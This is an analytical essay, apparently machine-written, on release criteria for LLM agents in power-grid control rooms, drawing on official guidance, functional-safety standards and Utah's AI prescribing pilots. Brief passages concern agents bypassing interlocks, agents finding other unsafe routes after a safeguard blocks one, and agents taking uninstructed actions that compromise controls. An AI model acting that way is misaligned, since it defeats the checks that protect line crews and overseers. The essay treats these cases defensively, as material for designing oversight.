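*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains the most direct official statement about LLMs. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false data. Safety here means protection from physical harm. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote the document with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries.

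The agencies do not define "safety decision". Deciding that both crews have left a line is clearly a safety decision, so the control-room agent should not make it alone. If an interlock makes that decision from the crews' keys, the company could argue that the agent only proposes. An agent that drafts orders for approval is harder to classify, because the agencies also worry about operators acting on false information.

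The guidance assumes that LLMs will mostly operate away from the equipment. It uses the Purdue model, which sorts industrial networks into levels, from sensors and switches at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, perhaps using data exported from the lower levels. The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the operational network without giving the AI permanent access to it. An agent could draft orders under such a design, but it would need a connection to the switches to issue them.

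CISA and its partners recommend that operators test AI in stages. Operators start on infrastructure built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick repetition. They then move to more realistic systems, which may include real hardware but are still separate from live operations. The AI should enter production, for further tests, only after "sufficient testing" on these systems.

This procedure doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A company could follow the guidance and stop after 100 trial requests without a dangerous order. By the 3/t rule, it could then claim only that fewer than 3 percent of requests lead to a dangerous order, which at the agent's workload could mean almost 550 dangerous orders a year. Another company could follow the same guidance but stop after 625,000 requests without a dangerous order, which would let it claim that its agent meets the SIL 1 ceiling.

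The agencies also want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety limits. Again they give no numbers, and the choice of what to count matters as much as the number. An agent that failed at ten times the SIL 1 ceiling would issue a dangerous order only about once in 14 months, so a threshold based on those orders would be reached far too late. Staff corrections are frequent enough to count, but without a set number, one company might return to its non-AI system when staff correct more than 15 of a month's 1,500 orders, while another might wait for 300.

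The only performance figures in the guidance come from an invented example, an AI system that predicts when a generator needs maintenance. The system should cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent, and its data should use no more than 80 percent of the network's capacity. The requirement closest to safety is that false alarms be "rare", but the example sets no numerical limit on errors.

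All of this is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment. They advise owners to ask first whether an established technology would meet their needs. For switching requests, a fixed form and a conventional program might handle many of the simple cases.

### The May 2026 guidance on agents

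Australia's cyber security agency and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain later published advice specifically on AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) mainly covers agents based on LLMs. It is about IT environments and refers readers to the December guidance for governance in operational technology, but its intended readers include operators of critical infrastructure.

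Its main rule is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. Organisations should start with clearly defined tasks, widen the agent's access and independence in phases, and evaluate it continuously to decide when to extend or withdraw its authority. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

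Returning a line to service is not a low-risk task, so on a literal reading of the guidance, the control-room agent could not do it. Other tasks, such as sending messages to crews, can easily be mistaken for low-risk ones. The agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which could help a company identify these tasks.

The text is not entirely consistent about what agents may do. Besides its rule about low-risk tasks, it recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. Several agents may all miss the same problems. Other recommendations fit the evidence better. The text says that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and that agents should have no write access to their own logs.

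The agencies say they offer no pass mark because existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and capture real conditions only partially, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". They advise organisations to assume, until methods mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The reasoning is similar to that behind remedial action schemes, but there are no equivalent simulations to show whether the containment is good enough.

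### NIST's unwritten profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may eventually provide more detail. It adapts its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any organisation that uses AI, to particular fields in documents called profiles. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a profile for critical infrastructure in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a two-page concept note dated April 7. The profile would direct operators towards suitable practices and help them state their requirements to developers and suppliers.

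The note lists needs that the profile will address, including deterministic behaviour, fail-safe operation, explainability and rigorous testing. It contains no criteria yet. No draft had replaced it by the autumn: NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on September 30, 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note. (NIST now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call AI.)

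Deterministic behaviour would be an awkward criterion for the control-room agent. It is hard to achieve with an LLM, and an agent that always gave the same answer could still misread the same message every time. Determinism makes failures easier to reproduce and investigate, but not rarer. In several of the note's examples, the firm guarantee comes from a component that isn't learned, as with robots that have "deterministic fail-safe controllers".

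In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Under one practice, a kind of re-entry criterion, the organisation should verify and strengthen containment after an incident before the agent resumes work. But an incident here means significant uninstructed actions by the agent that compromised its operator's policies, controls or security measures. It would probably count if the control-room agent bypassed the interlock, but it might not if the agent misread a crew's message and issued a fatal order within its authority.

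### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these texts with the force of law. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that the high-risk category does not cover every AI system in those sectors.

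Under the definition adopted in 2024, a safety component either performs a safety function or could endanger people or property if it failed. The control-room agent meets the second test. However, an explanatory passage in the Act says that safety components of infrastructure directly protect it, or people and property, but are not necessary for it to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres. A company could argue that an agent that writes switching orders is part of ordinary operations and so falls outside the category. That would be an odd result, because the agent would escape duties that apply to a pressure monitor despite being more dangerous.

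Systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work, are also exempt. A company might claim this exemption for an agent that drafts orders, and would have to document why the agent qualifies.

If the agent is high-risk, most duties fall on its provider, usually the business that develops it or sells it under its own name. A grid company that took a general-purpose model and put it to this use could itself become the provider. Before release, the provider must:

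- identify the risks and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable
- test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set beforehand and that suit the intended purpose
- show suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions
- design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, and so that it logs events automatically
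- compile technical documentation that lets the authorities check all this.

The second duty comes closest to an evidence threshold. It prevents a provider from choosing a pass mark after running the tests, but the provider still picks the number. One dangerous order in 1,000 requests and one in 208,000 are both probabilistic thresholds. A national authority could later object that the first does not suit the system's purpose, and the provider could face a fine. But no outside body has to agree to the threshold before release, because providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own conformity.

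The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. In that time, the control-room agent would handle about 9,100 requests in one room. If it issued no dangerous orders, that record would support a claim of at most one dangerous order in about 3,000 requests. A company that wanted to use the agent's operating record as evidence would have to keep its logs for much longer.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force a week earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The stated reason was that the supporting technical standards and the bodies that assess conformity were not ready. For AI built into products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties apply from August 2, 2028. For railway equipment, the Commission must instead take the Act's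 requirements into account when it writes future railway rules.

Systems already in use on the new date get a grace period, and the amendment clarifies its scope (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). In general, the duties apply to such a system only when its design changes significantly. A company that installed the control-room agent in November 2027 might avoid them until it made such a change. It could matter a great deal whether a new model under the same name counts as a significant change. By the reasoning that NERC applies to remedial action schemes, it should count as one.

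### ISO/IEC TR 5469: how the AI is used and what anyone can verify

The 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety from ISO and IEC, ISO/IEC TR 5469, takes a more precise approach. It grades AI on two scales. One consists of the three technology classes that the next edition of IEC 61508 adopts, which depend on whether engineers have methods to verify the properties they need. The other is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does. The examples here apply the levels to the control room:

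| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | The agent alone determines that a line is safe to energize |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | A model looks for faults in the interlock's sensors |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with or without automatic decisions | An LLM helps to write the interlock's program |
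| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The agent issues orders and an interlock checks them |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An agent on a separate network summarises last month's outages |

Without an interlock, the agent would be at level A1 and probably in class III, so more testing would not help within the scheme. The company would have to change the agent's role.

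An interlock moves the agent to level C, but the agent's error rate still matters because every dangerous order is a demand on the interlock. If the agent issues one dangerous order in 1,000 requests, the interlock faces about 18 demands a year. Because that is more than one a year, IEC 61508 sets the interlock's failure limit per hour. Limiting the dangerous orders that reach the switches to one in 20 years would require a SIL 1 interlock. If the agent issued one dangerous order in 100,000 requests, the interlock would face a demand only about once in five and a half years and could miss a quarter of them, a requirement too weak to need a SIL. But showing that the agent was that good would take 300,000 requests without a dangerous order, or more than 16 years in one room, so it is easier to assume a poor agent and build a better interlock.

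The technical report offers guidance, not requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements that an assessor can check. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on it for class II, but TS 22440 does not resolve the control-room agent's main difficulty as long as LLMs belong in class III.

### Principles or thresholds

Compared with the older rules, the new texts differ less in their lack of numbers than in who can say no.

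| Text | Kind of criterion | What would clearly fail it | Who could refuse the agent before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, SIL 1 | Threshold, with a prescribed process for software | More than one dangerous failure in 208,000 requests | An independent assessor |
| NERC's PRC-012-2 | Procedure with a pass mark | A single malfunction that causes cascading | The reliability coordinator |
| CISA and partners | Principles and a test sequence | An LLM making safety decisions alone | Only the company |
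| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Principles | Unrestricted access to critical systems | Only the company |
| NIST's profile | None yet | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Procedure | Testing without thresholds set beforehand | Only the provider; authorities can act later |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Classification | Class III AI inside a safety function | Nobody, unless another standard or a contract adopts it |

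PRC-012-2 sets no maximum failure rate, but an owner cannot switch on a remedial action scheme until the reliability coordinator's objections are resolved. The European standard for railway software also sets no maximum error rate for machine learning, but a developer who wants to use a technique it lists as "not recommended" must persuade an assessor to accept it.

The case for principles is that a numerical threshold set today could soon measure the wrong thing. If regulators had required 90 percent on the Google team's easy questions, Claude Fable 5.1 would have failed and Claude Fable 5.2 would have passed, with no evidence that the newer model misreads fewer work permits. NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organisations carry out their practices. A fixed list of methods could also exclude better ones. Europe's postponement shows that duties can be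 delayed when the standards explaining how to meet them are not ready. NERC's advisory paper and the FDA's discussion paper reflect similar caution.

The objection is that nobody can fail a criterion such as "sufficient testing". After an accident, a company that ran 100 trials could say that it had judged them sufficient, and an investigator could not use the guidance to contradict it. Categorical criteria avoid this problem even without numbers, because an investigator can establish whether an agent had unrestricted access, or whether it alone decided that a line was safe. The problem is with criteria that use words of degree, such as "low-risk", "rare" and "mature".

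Pendleton and colleagues argue that safeguards must be in place before AI is so embedded in infrastructure that correcting mistakes becomes prohibitively expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They also expect AI to gradually displace human labour, which would leave fewer people able to step in. A threshold for falling back to human control is useless if no one in the control room still knows how to write a switching order.

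Changing technology is a strong reason not to fix benchmarks and methods, but a much weaker reason not to fix the tolerable rate of harm. How often a company may endanger a crew depends on what happens to the crew, which is the same whether the order comes from a relay, a clerk or a language model. Regulators could therefore set that rate now and leave open how companies show that they meet it, but they would have to accept that nobody can yet show this for some agents.

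## Staged release and a possible set of thresholds for LLM agents

Staged release means putting a system into service with little authority and giving it more as it meets evidence requirements set in advance. It suits a system whose failure modes are only partly known, because some of them will appear while the system can still do little harm. Recent official guidance recommends gradual adoption but leaves the company to decide what evidence each step requires.

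The control-room agent could start by drafting orders for staff to review and issue. Later it might issue some kinds of orders itself, first in one control room and then in several. Before each stage, the company should write down what evidence would justify advancing the agent and which events would return it to an earlier stage.

Without such conditions, operators may give an agent more authority out of habit. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a group of control-system suppliers hosted by the International Society of Automation, retells a fictional story about grid operators who find AI tools helpful and then come to depend on them. Because the tools have proved faster and less prone to error, the operators finally let them operate breakers unsupervised, without anyone having decided beforehand how much evidence that step needs.

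Going back also requires staff who are still in practice. The company could give them five of the 50 daily requests, chosen at random, so that five people each still write one order a day.

### Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah is trying staged release on patients. Under a one-year pilot that ends on October 5, 2027, an AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne to adults. It chooses among preapproved treatments on the basis of facial images and structured clinical data, and it may not prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

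1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews and approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. From then on, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The company's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), covers only the activities in the company's proposal. It forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm. It expires after 12 months unless the parties extend it.

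An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10 percent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

After 100 patients without a harmful error, the 3/t rule would give 95 percent confidence that the rate of such errors is below about 3 percent. The upper bound would be 0.6 percent after 500 patients and 1.2 percent after 250 renewals.

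These figures assume that the physicians notice every harmful error and that all cases in a stage are alike. If a class contains ten drugs in equal use, 250 renewals include only 25 of each. Even if the physicians find no harmful errors in those 25, the error rate for that drug could still be as high as about 11 percent.

The reviewers also need to agree on what counts as a harmful error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, they might disagree with three or four of the first 100 prescriptions, but a disagreement is not a harmful error if the physician would merely have preferred another cream.

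Later sampling can catch systematic errors because they recur. A 10 percent sample has a one in ten chance of including any particular error, but after the error has occurred 22 times, the chance that the sample includes at least one instance is 90 percent. If the error is a wrong prescription, 22 patients will already have received it.

Critics object to how quickly the physicians step back. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned Utah that human review was becoming "episodic rather than continuous". In April, the state's medical licensing board, which had no part in approving the Doctronic pilot, urged the state to suspend it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. The department described its task as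 judging whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief", a criterion that has no stated threshold.

According to Hooper Lundy, reviewers have so far rated the reported incidents in the Doctronic pilot no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". That is encouraging, but the rating comes from comparing the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians, so it would miss any error that both made.

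The pilots may also face a legal obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

### Why 500 clean cases may be enough for acne but not for switching

A wrong acne cream will usually irritate the skin or do nothing. The patient can notice this and stop using the cream, and a physician who finds the error the next day can still correct it. Each error affects one person. If the true rate of harmful errors were as high as 0.6 percent, there would be 60 among 10,000 patients, most of them mild. A regulator could reasonably accept that in exchange for quicker treatment, and would soon have enough cases to measure the rate more precisely.

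The control-room agent would handle 500 requests in ten days. A dangerous-order rate of 0.6 percent would mean about 110 dangerous orders a year, and a next-day review would find them only after the crew had been hurt. Showing that the agent meets the SIL 1 ceiling would take 625,000 requests without a dangerous order, which is 1,250 times as many requests as Nolla's second stage covers.

The Doctronic pilot falls somewhere between the two. The drugs it renews include treatments for diabetes and high blood pressure, so a wrong renewal could do serious harm, but often slowly enough for someone to intervene.

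Another advantage of Utah's stages is that the AI does the same task throughout and only the review changes, so evidence from one stage applies fairly well to the next. That would not be true if the control-room agent began by taking lines out of service and later moved on to returning them. A thousand correct orders to take lines out would not show whether the agent can tell that two crews have finished. The agent would need to write return orders from the start, with staff deciding whether to issue them, to produce relevant evidence.

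### Admitting agents as companies admit people

Some people would approve an agent much as a company approves a human operator, through an exam followed by supervised practice. NERC requires real-time transmission grid operators to pass an exam, but nobody requires them to write 625,000 orders without a dangerous error, which would take 284 years at ten orders a day, 220 days a year. If companies trust people on much less evidence, demanding so much more of software may seem unfair.

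The Utah pilots already treat software somewhat like a licensed professional. Dinsmore points out that prescribing is normally reserved for licensed professionals, and Fortune (2026) reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same legal standard as a doctor. The suppliers' briefing compares an AI tool that learns by observing grid operators to a trainee learning on the job.

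The main reply is that examiners know from thousands of earlier trainees what a pass implies, a point that also limits the FDA's comparison with doctors. A trainee who can explain why both crews must report will nearly always remember to ask, and trainers know what makes people forget, such as fatigue or a change of shift. Nobody has comparable experience with LLM agents, and a model may explain a rule correctly but fail to apply it.

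Human errors are also more varied than a single model's. Suppose 100 control rooms employ 500 operators, and each operator has a one in 500 chance of holding a mistaken belief that leads to a dangerous order once in 1,000 requests. On average, one operator will hold it and will issue three or four dangerous orders a year. Suppose instead that one model runs all 100 rooms and has the same one in 500 chance of having that flaw. The average number of dangerous orders is the same. Most likely there will be none, but if the model does have the flaw, it will issue about 1,825 a year until someone notices.

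Supporters of licensing can answer that an agent can take a far longer exam than any person and retake it after every update. It also does not get tired. A company should use these advantages, which support adopting the procedure for licensing people (examination, supervised practice, and limited authority that can be revoked) but not the same pass mark.

Sanctions also differ. A doctor who harms patients may lose the right to practise. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as it keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The threat of liability can still influence the company, but the model has no career to lose. When a company suspends one operator, others can cover the work, but suspending a faulty model would stop it everywhere at once.

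### What a safety case adds

A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose the company wants 95 percent confidence that dangerous orders reach the switches in at most one request in 208,000, the SIL 1 ceiling. With an interlock, it can argue that the agent writes a dangerous order at most once in 1,000 requests and that the interlock misses at most one dangerous order in 208.

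About 3,700 trial requests without a dangerous order would support the first claim with 97.5 percent confidence. Blocking about 770 different dangerous orders without a miss would support the second with the same confidence. Together, the two tests would give at least 95 percent confidence in the result. One room would produce enough trial requests in 74 days, but would need 34 years to do so without an interlock.

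The test reports cannot show that the test orders resemble the agent's real mistakes. The safety case would have to justify that assumption, for example by explaining how staff collected the orders and whether they included cases where the permit register was wrong. It would also have to address dangers the interlock does not detect, such as a message telling a crew that a live line is dead.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also started to use safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. Three specialists from the University of York argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that research on these cases uses the name but leaves out much of the method.

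The York group's main objection is that much of the work on frontier AI starts when the model is finished, and bases the claim that it is safe to release on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. A traditional safety case records the decisions that made the system safe throughout its development. The group gives the example of aircraft engines. Manufacturers test how an engine withstands bird strikes, but they also base the claim that it is safe on years of design decisions.

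The York group also finds evidence presented without an argument. In one published example, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack is backed by evidence, but nothing explains why that evidence is sufficient. Unclear definitions of hazards are another problem. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cost billions of dollars or thousands of lives, which would exclude an order that killed two line workers. The York group asks whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the harm reaches that scale.

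The critique objects to how people write these cases but supports keeping the method. It recommends a log that lists each hazard, the steps taken to reduce it, and the name of whoever accepts the remaining risk. It also compares AI companies' own safety levels with SILs and suggests that shared industry standards for particular hazards would make the companies' levels clearer.

A transmission company would have trouble following all this advice. It can document the whole life of its interlock and its operating procedures, but if it rents the model, the vendor holds most of the evidence about training. This is another reason to make the claim depend mainly on the interlock.

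### Four grades of authority

The table is an illustration that draws on the rules for medical devices, grid control and functional safety. No regulator has adopted it. The control-room agent has a different role in each row.

| Authority | Criterion borrowed | Evidence needed | What withdraws permission | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only advice: the agent points out problems in requests | The medical test that benefits outweigh risks | Staff catch more planted errors with the advice than without it | Staff catch fewer errors with the advice than without it | A device's benefit is fairly stable, but people may check less as they come to trust the agent |
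| Reversible action within fixed limits: the agent takes ten small lines out of service, and people restore them | Limited impact, extended to cover injuries | Simulations of all 1,024 combinations of lines, and separate equipment that blocks every other command | A command outside the limits reaches a switch, or the grid changes and nobody repeats the studies | A remedial action scheme responds to set conditions, but the agent chooses when to act and may repeat a mistake |
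| Action with wide effect: the agent also returns lines to service, and an interlock checks every order | A SIL for the interlock | About 3,700 clean trial requests and 770 blocked test orders, plus the evidence for the interlock's own SIL | A dangerous order reaches a switch, the agent bypasses the interlock, or refusals exceed a set number | A new model may make mistakes that the test orders did not represent |
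| The safety function itself: the agent alone decides that a line is safe to energize | A SIL for the agent | The prescribed development methods, or 625,000 clean requests on one unchanged version | One dangerous order, or a change of model | No accepted method verifies an LLM, and the record ends with each version |

The agent as first described, which returns lines to service on its own judgement, belongs in the last row and should not receive permission today. Adding an interlock that gets its information from the crews' keys moves it up one row. Using a better model would not change its row, because the row depends on what the agent is allowed to do and on the systems around it.

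For the first row, a moderate-sized trial would be enough. If staff catch 75 percent of planted errors without the advice and 85 percent with it, a trial with about 250 planted errors in each group would detect that improvement about four times in five. The company should repeat the trial every year, because people may gradually stop checking.

In the third row, the company needs a warning before an accident happens, and it can use the interlock's refusals for this. The safety case allows the agent at most one dangerous order per 1,000 requests. At that rate, the interlock should refuse about 1.5 orders a month, and six or more refusals in a month would occur by chance only about once in 18 years. If a new model wrote dangerous orders five times as often, about three months in four would have six or more refusals. A rule that withdraws permission at six refusals would catch a large deterioration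 quickly and cause few false alarms. It would miss dangerous orders that the interlock does not recognise, so staff would still have to review a sample of the orders the interlock permits.

The company should also count how many requests the agent completes both safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify and enforce safe behaviour. In one study, based on the τ-bench customer-service tasks, a safeguard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. Agents found other unsafe routes, however, and in most settings they still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such findings as very low, and this one comes from a single study, but it is still a good reason to send a request to staff after the safeguard first blocks an action.

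Most of the numbers in the table depend on the limit the company chose, and another company might justify different ones. The York group objects to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because their value comes from being fitted to the system. The table is therefore better used as a set of default requirements, which a company could replace if it persuaded an independent assessor that different evidence was at least as strong.

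### How other proposals draw the line

The suppliers' briefing proposes "bright-line criteria" that depend on how critical the controlled equipment is. For the most critical systems, such as those whose misuse could cause a cascading blackout, generative AI may guide an operator but may not act, and a human "command broker" makes each decision. The same rule applies to systems of medium criticality. Generative AI may take limited actions by itself only at the lowest level. The society states that the briefing is not its official position.

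Under these bright-line criteria, the control-room agent could write orders but never issue them, even with an interlock. That is stricter than the third row of the table, and it is practical because an investigator can easily establish whether a person issued a command. But a human approver may catch only some bad orders, while an interlock with good coverage can catch nearly all. A company that met the criteria with a tired approver and no interlock could therefore be less safe than one that broke them but had a good interlock.

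The briefing allows other machine learning to act without a person even in the most critical systems, because it considers such programs deterministic and therefore testable. One of its own invented examples casts doubt on this, since the forecast involved may be deterministic but is still wrong. In the example, a conventional machine-learning forecast overestimates how much power an electric vehicle charging station can use. An AI assistant recommends limits based on the forecast, and a human operator accepts them. The command broker does not detect the error, the line feeding the station overloads, and the area loses power.

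The briefing also describes an approach closer to the third row. When digital controllers became too complex to verify, engineers on some systems where failure would have extremely severe consequences surrounded the controllers with a simpler logic device that they could test fully. This precedent suggests that suppliers could move their line for an LLM agent with a sufficiently simple and well-tested interlock.

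Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four modes of human oversight for embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world. They match these modes to infrastructure sectors based on task complexity, risk and the severity of consequences. This is a useful starting point for national policy, but a single control room contains tasks suited to each of the four modes, so a company would have to apply the same factors to each task.

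Other proposals set a minimum standard for every agent. In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, calls for mandatory rules in the United States. Companies would have to protect agents against malicious instructions hidden in what they read, let people override consequential decisions, log every autonomous action and isolate the agent to limit the damage if an attacker takes it over. These rules would suit every row of the table. They can be applied without knowing an agent's failure rate, and an inspector could check whether a company had followed them.

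In a paper that the Carnegie Endowment published in December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues also argue for early safeguards on the grounds that investment in AI is now strong enough to cover the cost. They point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since data centres need power, water and communications. A blackout could therefore disable the control-room agent's model just when the company needs dozens of switching orders to restore supply, so the entry criterion in every row where the agent acts includes the ability to return to human staff.

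### The cost of waiting and the cost of releasing too early

Delaying release can also harm people. Nolla argues that its app will reach patients who would otherwise wait a long time or receive no care. A founder of Doctronic, quoted in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, puts the avoidable medical cost of patients not taking their medication at over $100 billion a year. Both have products to sell, and the $100 billion figure covers every reason for missing medication, not just slow renewals. But a regulator who counted only the AI's errors would ignore the patients harmed by delay.

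The control-room example shows how to compare the harm from delaying a good agent with the harm from releasing a bad one. Suppose staff in each of 100 control rooms issue one dangerous order every two years, or 50 a year in total. A good agent with an interlock would issue one every 20 years in each room, or five a year in total. Each year of delay would then lead to 45 more dangerous orders. But suppose the company has misjudged the system, and it lets through five dangerous orders a year in each room. If the company installed it in every room and took three months to notice, there would be about 112 more dangerous orders than with human staff over the same period.

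Suppose the company tries the agent in five rooms for three months before installing it in the other 95. If the agent is bad, those five rooms will probably see about six dangerous orders, and the chance of seeing none is only 0.2 percent. The company would almost certainly find out, after five or six more dangerous orders than usual instead of the 112 more it would have if it installed the agent in all 100 rooms at once. If the agent is good, the delay in the other rooms leads to about 11 more dangerous orders. On these figures, the trial is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is bad is more than about one in 11.

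A much longer trial could do more harm than good. Collecting 300,000 clean hours in five rooms would take almost seven years. In that time, a good agent would have prevented about 290 dangerous orders in the other 95 rooms. A short first stage can rule out an agent much worse than the staff, but it cannot show that the agent meets SIL 1. The justification for expanding the release then has to come from the interlock and the rest of the safety case.

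This comparison changes if the agent only saves money and is no safer than the staff. Delay then costs the company some savings, while early release puts the crews at risk, so the company has much less reason to hurry. Unclear rules can also cause delay. The suppliers' briefing reports that companies hesitate to invest because regulators have given them little guidance. Companies might prefer a strict but clear threshold to none.

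All these calculations depend on how often human staff now issue dangerous orders, which few companies are likely to know. A company considering an agent could start counting such orders, including those stopped by a tag or an alert colleague.
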